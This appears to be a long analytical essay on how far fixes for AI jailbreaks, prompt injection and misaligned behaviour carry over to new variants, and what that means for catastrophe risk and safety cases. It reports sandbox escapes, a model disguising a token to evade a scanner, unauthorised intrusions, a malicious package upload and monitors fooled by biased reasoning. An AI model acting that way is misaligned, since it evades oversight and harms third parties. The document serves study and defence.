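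More variety doesn't always help, though. Training image classifiers on a second type of distortion barely improved their resistance to unseen types, and KataGo still lost to a ring attack after nine rounds of training against different ring attacks. The examples have to vary in any feature on which the model could otherwise base an easy but wrong rule. A thousand requests to the library assistant, all framed as fiction, could name different members and books, but if they all began "Write a story", the assistant might learn to recognise only those words.

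Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, looked for this problem in classifiers that detect malicious prompts. He collected 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text, and trained linear probes on the internal signals of four language models. In the usual test, a probe trains on part of every dataset and classifies the rest. Fomin also left out one dataset at a time, trained the probe on the others and tested it on the omitted one.

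AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. For Meta's Llama 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 with whole datasets left out, which means the probe put about one pair in 11 in the wrong order instead of one in 250. Across the four models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, but accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by up to 25 points.

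Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. A second classifier identified the source with 89% to 97% accuracy, depending on which internal features it used. Yet Fomin doesn't claim to have found the cause of the gap. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts hardly changed the result, and none of seven standard remedies closed it. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and tested only fixed collections of prompts.

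Full guard models show a similar loss. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), guards trained on one of three datasets had F1 scores of 84 to 89 on new prompts from that dataset and 69 to 83 on the other two. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports scores of about 83 to 85 for four guards on held-out datasets. These scores are harder to interpret because a dataset held out from one guard's training may have been used to train another.

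A fix for one kind of failure may also weaken protection against others. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that changing a detector to catch more attacks from one family could make it catch fewer from others. Similarly, training image classifiers against strong warping made them more vulnerable to other distortions. The paper recommends reporting detection rates separately for each attack family, at a fixed rate of false alarms, so that an average doesn't hide such losses.

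### Reasons or conduct alone

The best evidence that explanations matter comes from the blackmail fix. Training on similar scenarios cut misconduct to about 3% when it included explanations of the good conduct, but only to 15% without them.

An example of good conduct is consistent with many possible rules. A transcript in which an AI leaves a rival system alone could teach a model to respect other systems, to avoid unusual actions, or to overlook the chance to interfere. An explanation of the AI's choice narrows down the possible rules, and it can apply to situations that look nothing like the example. The 97% cut in covert actions also fits this account, because that training taught models to recall written principles and apply them.

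However, a fix can carry over without teaching any reasons. Peng and colleagues' guard learned only which prompts to block, and about 94% of its protection carried over to the hidden variants. Teaching principles also doesn't guarantee transfer. OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason about its usage policies, but 78% of requests still got through when reworded in the past tense.

The table also can't be used to separate the effect of teaching reasons from the effect of easier tests. The two repairs that taught reasons most directly, for blackmail and covert behaviour, were never tested against an attacker trained to defeat them, while KataGo, which learned from examples of good play, was. The closest to a fair comparison comes from Le and colleagues, whose agents resisted adaptive attackers better with written policies than with stored attacks. But a policy also includes warning signs and instructions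 for responding, so the improvement may not come from the reasons alone.

### How closely variants resemble what was seen

Defending against new jailbreaks would be easier if they were mostly old tricks in new combinations. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (October 2025) tests this idea on attacks from 32 research papers published over two years. An automated process extracted the skills each attack uses and compressed them into a smaller dictionary of basic skills, which a language model described in ordinary words. The researchers then tried to reconstruct unseen attacks from a few entries in a dictionary built from earlier attacks. This worked well, and better as the dictionary covered more skills.

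The library assistant might receive a French story in which a woman asks for her father's loan record. The story combines fiction, translation and a false identity. A developer could have seen each of these before, even if the story itself looks new.

Training models on varied combinations of the basic skills substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several messages, and kept over-refusal low. Covering more skills mattered more than adding more attacks.

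The reconstruction result is weaker evidence than the training result, because a larger dictionary offers more ways to match any new attack and should therefore do somewhat better. A model may also fail to recognise a skill that a person would. Amateur Go players can stop nearly every ring attack once they understand one, but KataGo's networks could not.

Experiments with jailbreak filters broadly support the idea that a fix carries over better to attacks that resemble known ones. Peng and colleagues' filter blocked nearly all of its hidden variants, but most of these were similar to a known method. Piet and colleagues' detector missed most attacks from two unfamiliar automated methods.

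A detector can miss a known trick that arrives in an unfamiliar format. Prompt-injection detectors are classifiers that scan what an agent's tools return, such as emails or database records, for planted instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 of them on three benchmarks. The table shows the share of planted instructions that four of the detectors each caught when their thresholds allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs.

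| Detector | BIPIA (emails, tables and code) | AgentDojo (simulated office and banking tools) | τ-bench (simulated customer service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

A developer who relied on BIPIA would choose PIGuard and get almost no protection on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. None contained the attacks used in the test, but the training and test attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of documents.

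Having seen an attack's wording in training did not appear to help PIGuard. It had trained on 53 of the 62 instructions that Liu planted in the τ-bench records, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the records containing those 53 and 55.8% of the records containing the other nine, though nine is a small number for comparison. Horizon-Labs, by contrast, had trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. It did best on both agent benchmarks, even though Liu found none of their attacks in the parts of its training data he searched.

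False alarms carried over between the two agent benchmarks more reliably than protection did. Liu found that the correlation between the detectors' rankings on the two benchmarks, which equals 1 when the order is identical, was 0.67 for false alarms and only 0.28 for detection. A developer can therefore use one benchmark to spot a detector that blocks too much, as when PIGuard flagged a message that merely confirmed a changed password, but it is a much poorer guide to which attacks the detector will miss.

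*UniGuard* (2026) suggests why format matters. It found that a pretrained guard's representations of the same safety problem weren't close together when the problem appeared as a prompt, a response, a conversation or a record of an agent's actions. Training on several formats helped with unseen kinds of agent input. Developers therefore need to consider the input's format, as well as the trick a person would recognise, when judging whether a new failure resembles the ones they trained on.

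### Training without any jailbreaks

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that resists jailbreaks surprisingly well without being trained on any, which suggests that a fix can carry over to attacks unlike its training examples. The defence leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts a fifth of its *attention heads*, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. As the model reads a prompt, the defence multiplies each chosen head's output by a factor between one fifth and five. Training determines which heads are chosen and how the defence sets the factors.

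The standard version trained on 15 harmless requests and 15 harmful ones. The harmful ones were five plain requests, five jailbreaks written by people, and five requests with automatically generated strings. The researchers then repeated the training with 15 harmful requests of a single kind and tested each version against nine kinds of attack on five open models.

| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests with alarming words refused |
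|---|---|---|
| Three kinds | 96.6% | 10.1% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Automatically generated strings only | 97.2% | 11.4% |

Mixing three kinds of attack in training brought no clear benefit, though each kind supplied only five examples. The choice of individual prompts may matter as much as the kind of attack. One model, DeepSeek 7B, rejected 93% of human-written jailbreaks when trained only on plain requests, but 73% when trained on the mix, which included examples of such jailbreaks.

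The 96.4% figure somewhat overstates the defence's strength, because the five models already rejected 71% of the attacks on average without the defence, with a range of 43% to 87%. From that baseline, training on plain requests cut successful attacks by about 88%, the same as training on three kinds of attack. The nine kinds of attack also overlap. One is the plain harmful request itself, and six use automatically generated strings.

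The extra over-refusal was small, since the undefended models already refused 8.6% of the harmless requests that contained alarming words. Over-refusal needs checking because models conventionally fine-tuned on the same 30 mixed examples rejected 96.1% of attacks but gave helpful answers to only a quarter of ordinary harmless requests.

The defence probably strengthens the models' existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. Obidov and colleagues took the refusals in the training data from the models' own behaviour, and all five models rejected most plain harmful requests before any repair. A jailbreak works by keeping that tendency from taking effect, so strengthening it could help against many disguises at once. If so, this is a disposition-level fix, and it offers less hope for failures where the model has no good tendency to strengthen. *Steering Beyond the Support* also describes a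 defence that needs no knowledge of jailbreak methods. It simulates the internal signals of a jailbroken model and trains against those.

### Fixed tests and deliberate searches

Obidov and colleagues ran adaptive tests on the version trained only on plain requests. One attacker optimised strings against the defended model, and another kept rewording its prompts in response to the model's answers. The defence rejected 85.2% of these attacks on average, with rates from 71% to 98% depending on the model and the attack.

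The defence rejected 94.7% of attacks from the same two methods when they were not adapted to it. Adapting them nearly tripled the share of attacks that succeeded, from 5.3% to 14.8%. Compared with the undefended models, the defence reduced successful attacks by 64% when the methods were adapted, down from 87% when they were not.

Comparing different tests of the same repaired system is the fairest way to judge how much the kind of test matters, because the fix doesn't change. Two earlier cases allow a similar comparison.

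| Repaired system | Failures, attacker not adapted to it | Failures, attacker adapted to it |
|---|---|---|
| Go program after nine rounds of repair | 5% | 59% |
| Language model after one repair against an attacking model | 4% | 9% |
| Five models with the plain-request defence | 5% | 15% |

All three systems look about equally safe in the middle column. The size of the increase depends partly on the attacker's resources, and the Go attacker had far more training than the others. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

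The kind of test therefore explains much of the disagreement between the optimistic and pessimistic cases, but not all of it. If Peng and colleagues' filter lost the same proportion of its protection under adaptive attack as the plain-request defence did, its 93.6% cut would fall to about 69%, still far above the 16% for KataGo's first repair. This is only a guess, since a stronger attacker might weaken the filter much more.

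Results also vary between fixed tests. Misspelling the role-play prompts removed about half the protection of OpenAI's 2023 update, although nobody was searching for weaknesses in it. PIGuard caught 95% of planted instructions on one fixed benchmark and 2% on another. In these examples, how the training data relates to the variants matters more than how hard an attacker tries.

How closely new variants resemble the training examples matters more when an attacker is searching for failures. Someone who writes a held-out test chooses variants that seem natural, and some will happen to resemble the training examples. An attacker who gets feedback moves toward the variants that the training covered worst. A fix with a few large gaps can therefore do well on average in a held-out test and still fail quickly under a search, as happened with KataGo.

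The highest transfer figures for misaligned behaviour come from fixes that no attacker has tried hard to defeat. Lynch and colleagues searched for and found several new failures in models with Anthropic's newer training. But they looked for different kinds of misconduct and had no matching models without the training, so their results don't show how much of the protection remains under attack. A more direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same scenarios, one with explanations and one without. An attacking model would then write new scenarios for each copy and learn from the ones that made it misbehave. If the copy trained on explanations still misbehaved much less often, its advantage could not be due to an easy test.

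## What limited transfer means for preventing catastrophes

A developer needs less transfer when failures are low-stakes than when they are high-stakes. For low-stakes failures, a fix that stops only the observed failure may be enough, because the developer can fix the variants as they turn up.

### When finding and fixing is enough

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) argues that when stakes are low, the developer doesn't have to anticipate difficult inputs, because they can train the system on the inputs that actually occur. The system may behave badly for a while when new kinds of input arrive, but retraining eventually corrects it, and the bad decisions in between do little harm.

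Christiano also states this formally. Let *ρ* be the largest loss one decision can cause, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before its developer can retrain it on the results, and *T* the total number of decisions. He aims to keep the total loss, relative to a system that always decides well, to at most a constant times *ρk*√*T*. If *T* grows a hundredfold, this limit grows tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth.

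The product *ρk* is the damage the system can do before retraining. If a single decision can destroy everything at stake, *ρ* alone equals that total loss, and the limit guarantees nothing. Faster retraining doesn't help, since *k* can't fall below one.

Even in the low-stakes case, the argument requires that somebody can judge the decisions correctly and that the AI systems cannot corrupt their own retraining or quickly seize resources. The mathematical guarantee holds only for learning problems simpler than training neural networks, though Christiano expects networks to behave similarly. He also warns that a low-stakes world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands. He treats catastrophes as a separate problem, which he did not yet know how to formulate.

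Peng and colleagues describe a similar limit to rapid response. They write that relying on it alone "may be inadequate" if a single malicious output can directly cause substantial harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to such cases. It tracks a capability only if the risk it poses is "instantaneous or irremediable", as well as severe, plausible, measurable and new.

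### How quickly a low success rate adds up

Attacks on Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned guard succeeded 12% of the time without generated training examples and about 1.3% of the time with them. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has a 72% chance of at least one success at the 12% rate (1 − 0.88¹⁰) and a 12% chance at the 1.3% rate. At the lower rate, 100 attempts raise the chance to 73%.

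The fix therefore forces an attacker to make about ten times as many attempts. This is a real obstacle if each attempt takes an hour or risks a banned account, but hardly one if a program can make 100 attempts in a few minutes.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a filter reliably blocks a prompt, sending it 100 times won't get it through, so the calculation overstates the danger from someone who keeps repeating one approach. Someone who learns from each refusal is more dangerous than the calculation implies.

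Attempts can also accumulate when nobody is attacking, because a persistent model makes them itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which said to post them to GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up.

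### Fifty kinds of failure

A second calculation shows how much transfer matters when failures happen by accident. Suppose a system has 50 kinds of failure, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per use, and people use it 10,000 times. The developer immediately notices and completely fixes every failure. Each kind has a 63% chance of appearing (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), so about 32 kinds appear. If 1% of first appearances are catastrophic, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 27%.

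Now suppose the 50 kinds form five families of ten, and fixing one kind also removes the other nine in its family. Every family will almost certainly appear, but only once, so there are about five first appearances and the risk is about 5%.

Most fixes fall between these extremes. The next table assumes that the first fix in each family lowers the failure rate of the nine relatives by a given percentage, and that later fixes remove only the kind of failure that was seen. Two of the percentages come from the earlier cases, but nobody knows whether they would apply to failures like these.

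| Cut in the relatives' failure rate | Kinds that appear | Risk of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 27% |
| 16% (KataGo's first repair) | 29 | 25% |
| 50% | 21 | 19% |
| 94% (hidden variants in Peng and colleagues' test) | 7 | 7% |
| 100% | 5 | 5% |

Halving the rate at which unseen variants occur achieves only a little over a third of the possible reduction in risk, because many of them still occur, just later.

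With no fixes, the system would fail about 50 times and the risk of catastrophe would be 39%, so fixing each failure individually doesn't help much over this period. It helps more as use grows. Over 100,000 uses, the probability of a catastrophe would be 99% with no fixes, 39% if the developer fixes each kind of failure individually, and 5% if each fix removes the whole family. Fixes of this sort can't lower the risk below 5%, because somebody has to see one failure from each family before it can be removed.

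The assumptions are generous to the developer in several ways. For example, developers don't notice every failure immediately. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it, so for seven months nobody could have made a fix in response to it. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity.

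Real failures also differ in how often they occur. The common kinds appear early and get fixed, which leaves the rare ones. If the rare ones tend to be worse, the number of failures will fall faster than the risk. Each new model may bring new kinds of failure, and fixes can introduce others. An attacker who searches for failures will trigger them far more often than chance would.

The 1% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 0.1%, the risk would fall from 3% to 0.5% instead of from 27% to 5%. Making failures less harmful can therefore help as much as making fixes broader.

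### Time to respond

Defenders of fixing failures as they are found can reply that many catastrophic misuses need a long series of exchanges. Anthropic relies on that length for its weapons filters, because it expects to fix a jailbreak before anyone could finish a weapons project.

The argument is weaker when an AI system does the work itself. The test runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a fix that takes days would have come too late. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

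Ten hours is still long enough to interrupt a run. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring raising a concern. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious violation is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. So a long interaction may leave time to stop an agent even when there isn't time to retrain it. In that case the protection comes from monitoring, because retraining can only help against later attempts.

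### Warnings from minor failures

Another reply is that harmless failures may give early warning of dangerous ones. Peng and colleagues suggest asking how likely people are to use a jailbreak for something trivial, such as making a model repeat a swear word, before anyone uses the same method for something dangerous.

OpenAI's experience with its long-running model offers some support. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs and added monitoring. It found that improving on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.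 However, the replay reused known situations, and the company had only several weeks of further use to report.

A harmless failure is a useful warning only if the fix it prompts also works on the dangerous failure. Suppose exactly one of the 50 kinds is always catastrophic and the other 49 are harmless. If each fix removes only the kind observed, the dangerous kind still has a 63% chance of appearing within 10,000 uses, no matter how many harmless kinds are fixed. If each fix removes a whole family, the catastrophe happens only if the dangerous kind appears before any of its nine relatives, and the chance of that is about 10%. If the dangerous kind has no harmless relatives, no earlier failure can prompt a fix that prevents it.

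Minor failures seen before Anthropic's incidents had revealed the kind of failure involved but not how serious it could become. The company attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It had already reported milder forms of both. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business test, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials without permission. Yet the audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

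Better tests might have made the warning clearer. Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The lower rate is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

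Anthropic also found that adding more alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. This suggests that some protection against the underlying fault can carry over, although the company could not trace the fault to a single cause.

Minor failures would be an especially poor guide to a model that behaves well until it can do serious damage. Developers might still learn from misconduct that a safeguard stopped or that the model abandoned. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argues that developers should count an attempt as an incident even if it never succeeds. This would give them more warnings to learn from before harm occurs.

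### Safeguards that fail together

Developers can also combine safeguards so that a dangerous action has to get past all of them. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. This can reduce the risk far more than most of the individual fixes described so far.

Independence is hard to achieve, though. Suppose the three safeguards share a blind spot that covers 2% of dangerous actions. Each still misses 10% overall, but together they miss about 2.1%, roughly twenty times as many as if they failed independently.

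Anthropic found a blind spot like this when it checked which of its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. The cyber classifiers it released with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But new monitors that inspect the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's biased reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

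The incidents also had a common cause outside the models. The same external partner built all the tests, and misconfigurations left them connected to the internet. The models were also running without the cyber classifiers, as is standard in such tests, so several safeguards that would have worked were missing at the same time.

A capable agent may also look for gaps in the safeguards. In one of OpenAI's examples, a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the long-running model. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while the program was running. It stated that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A developer who multiplies the safeguards' miss rates, measured on ordinary actions, will underestimate the risk from such a model.

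### Training against inputs nobody can produce

If even one real failure is unacceptable, the developer has to find the flaw before it causes one. Ordinary adversarial training requires an actual input that makes the system fail, and sometimes nobody can produce one. Suppose the library assistant would hand over every member's loan record if it received an order with the director's digital signature. Testers who can't forge the signature can't trigger this failure.

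In 2019, Christiano and other alignment researchers discussed a possible solution called *relaxed adversarial training*. The attacker only has to describe an input, such as "any message with a valid signature from the director". An overseer with access to the model's internal signals estimates how likely the model is to do something unacceptable on such an input. The developer then trains the model to lower that estimate. In the library's case, the overseer might imitate the internal signal for a valid signature and see what the assistant does.

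Describing a dangerous input is easier than producing one, so this training could cover failures that no ordinary test would reveal. But it could penalise a safe model for its supposed behaviour on inputs that could never exist. The overseer must also predict behaviour from internal signals, which researchers can do only to a limited extent. For example, when Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal signals, it found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

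Some existing methods resemble parts of the proposal, such as Anthropic's suppression of test-related signals in Sonnet 4.5 and the jailbreak defence that trains against simulated internal signals. In 2021 Christiano expected that methods for finding out what a model knows would help against treacherous behaviour, since a model behaving treacherously in some sense already knows about the problem.

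### What developers say they must show first

OpenAI's agents were involved in several security incidents in 2026, and more occurred by different routes after the company made repairs. This is weak evidence about trained fixes because the repairs were mainly to isolation, network limits and monitoring.

Developers can't show that a system is safe from catastrophes just by waiting to see whether one happens. If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. In the example with 50 kinds of failure, the initial chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 20,000 per use. Showing that the risk is lower than this would take about 60,000 uses without a catastrophe, and a system with this risk would cause three on average over that many uses. Developers need evidence from tests in which failure does no harm, and reasons to think the system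 behaves the same way outside those tests.

A *safety case* is meant to bring such evidence together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress. They cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as the Indian Express'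 *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

The guidelines also make it easier to stop a training run. 卜淑情 writes in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a separate staff member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because it depends on listing the risks in advance.

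In November, OpenAI extended the approach beyond training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company says that during research it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without live internet access. It also tests the safeguards around a model adaptively, by having its strongest models try to break out of this containment.

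In Christiano's terms, containment and monitoring are meant to make a high-stakes situation low-stakes. Containment reduces the harm one bad decision can do, and monitoring lets people respond sooner. Finding and fixing failures is then much safer, but only while the containment holds.

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, thinks this is not enough. He resigned and wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wants safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had already withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and more willing to act without permission. That decision shows that a bad test result can stop a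 release, but not how many serious failures the tests would miss.

OpenAI has also asked outsiders to check some of its claims. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. They will assess whether training encouraged this behavior, whether strong tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The assessors will see only selected models and data. thezvi thinks this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

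In a later proposal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross an agreed capability threshold. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the models. OpenAI says monitoring becomes harder as models improve. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

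Anthropic similarly wants several layers of protection, but also wants Claude to behave properly when the other layers fail. It has added tests based on its incidents and now sets requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. But it says finding the most concerning behaviour before release is an unsolved problem, and gives this as one reason to slow frontier model development.
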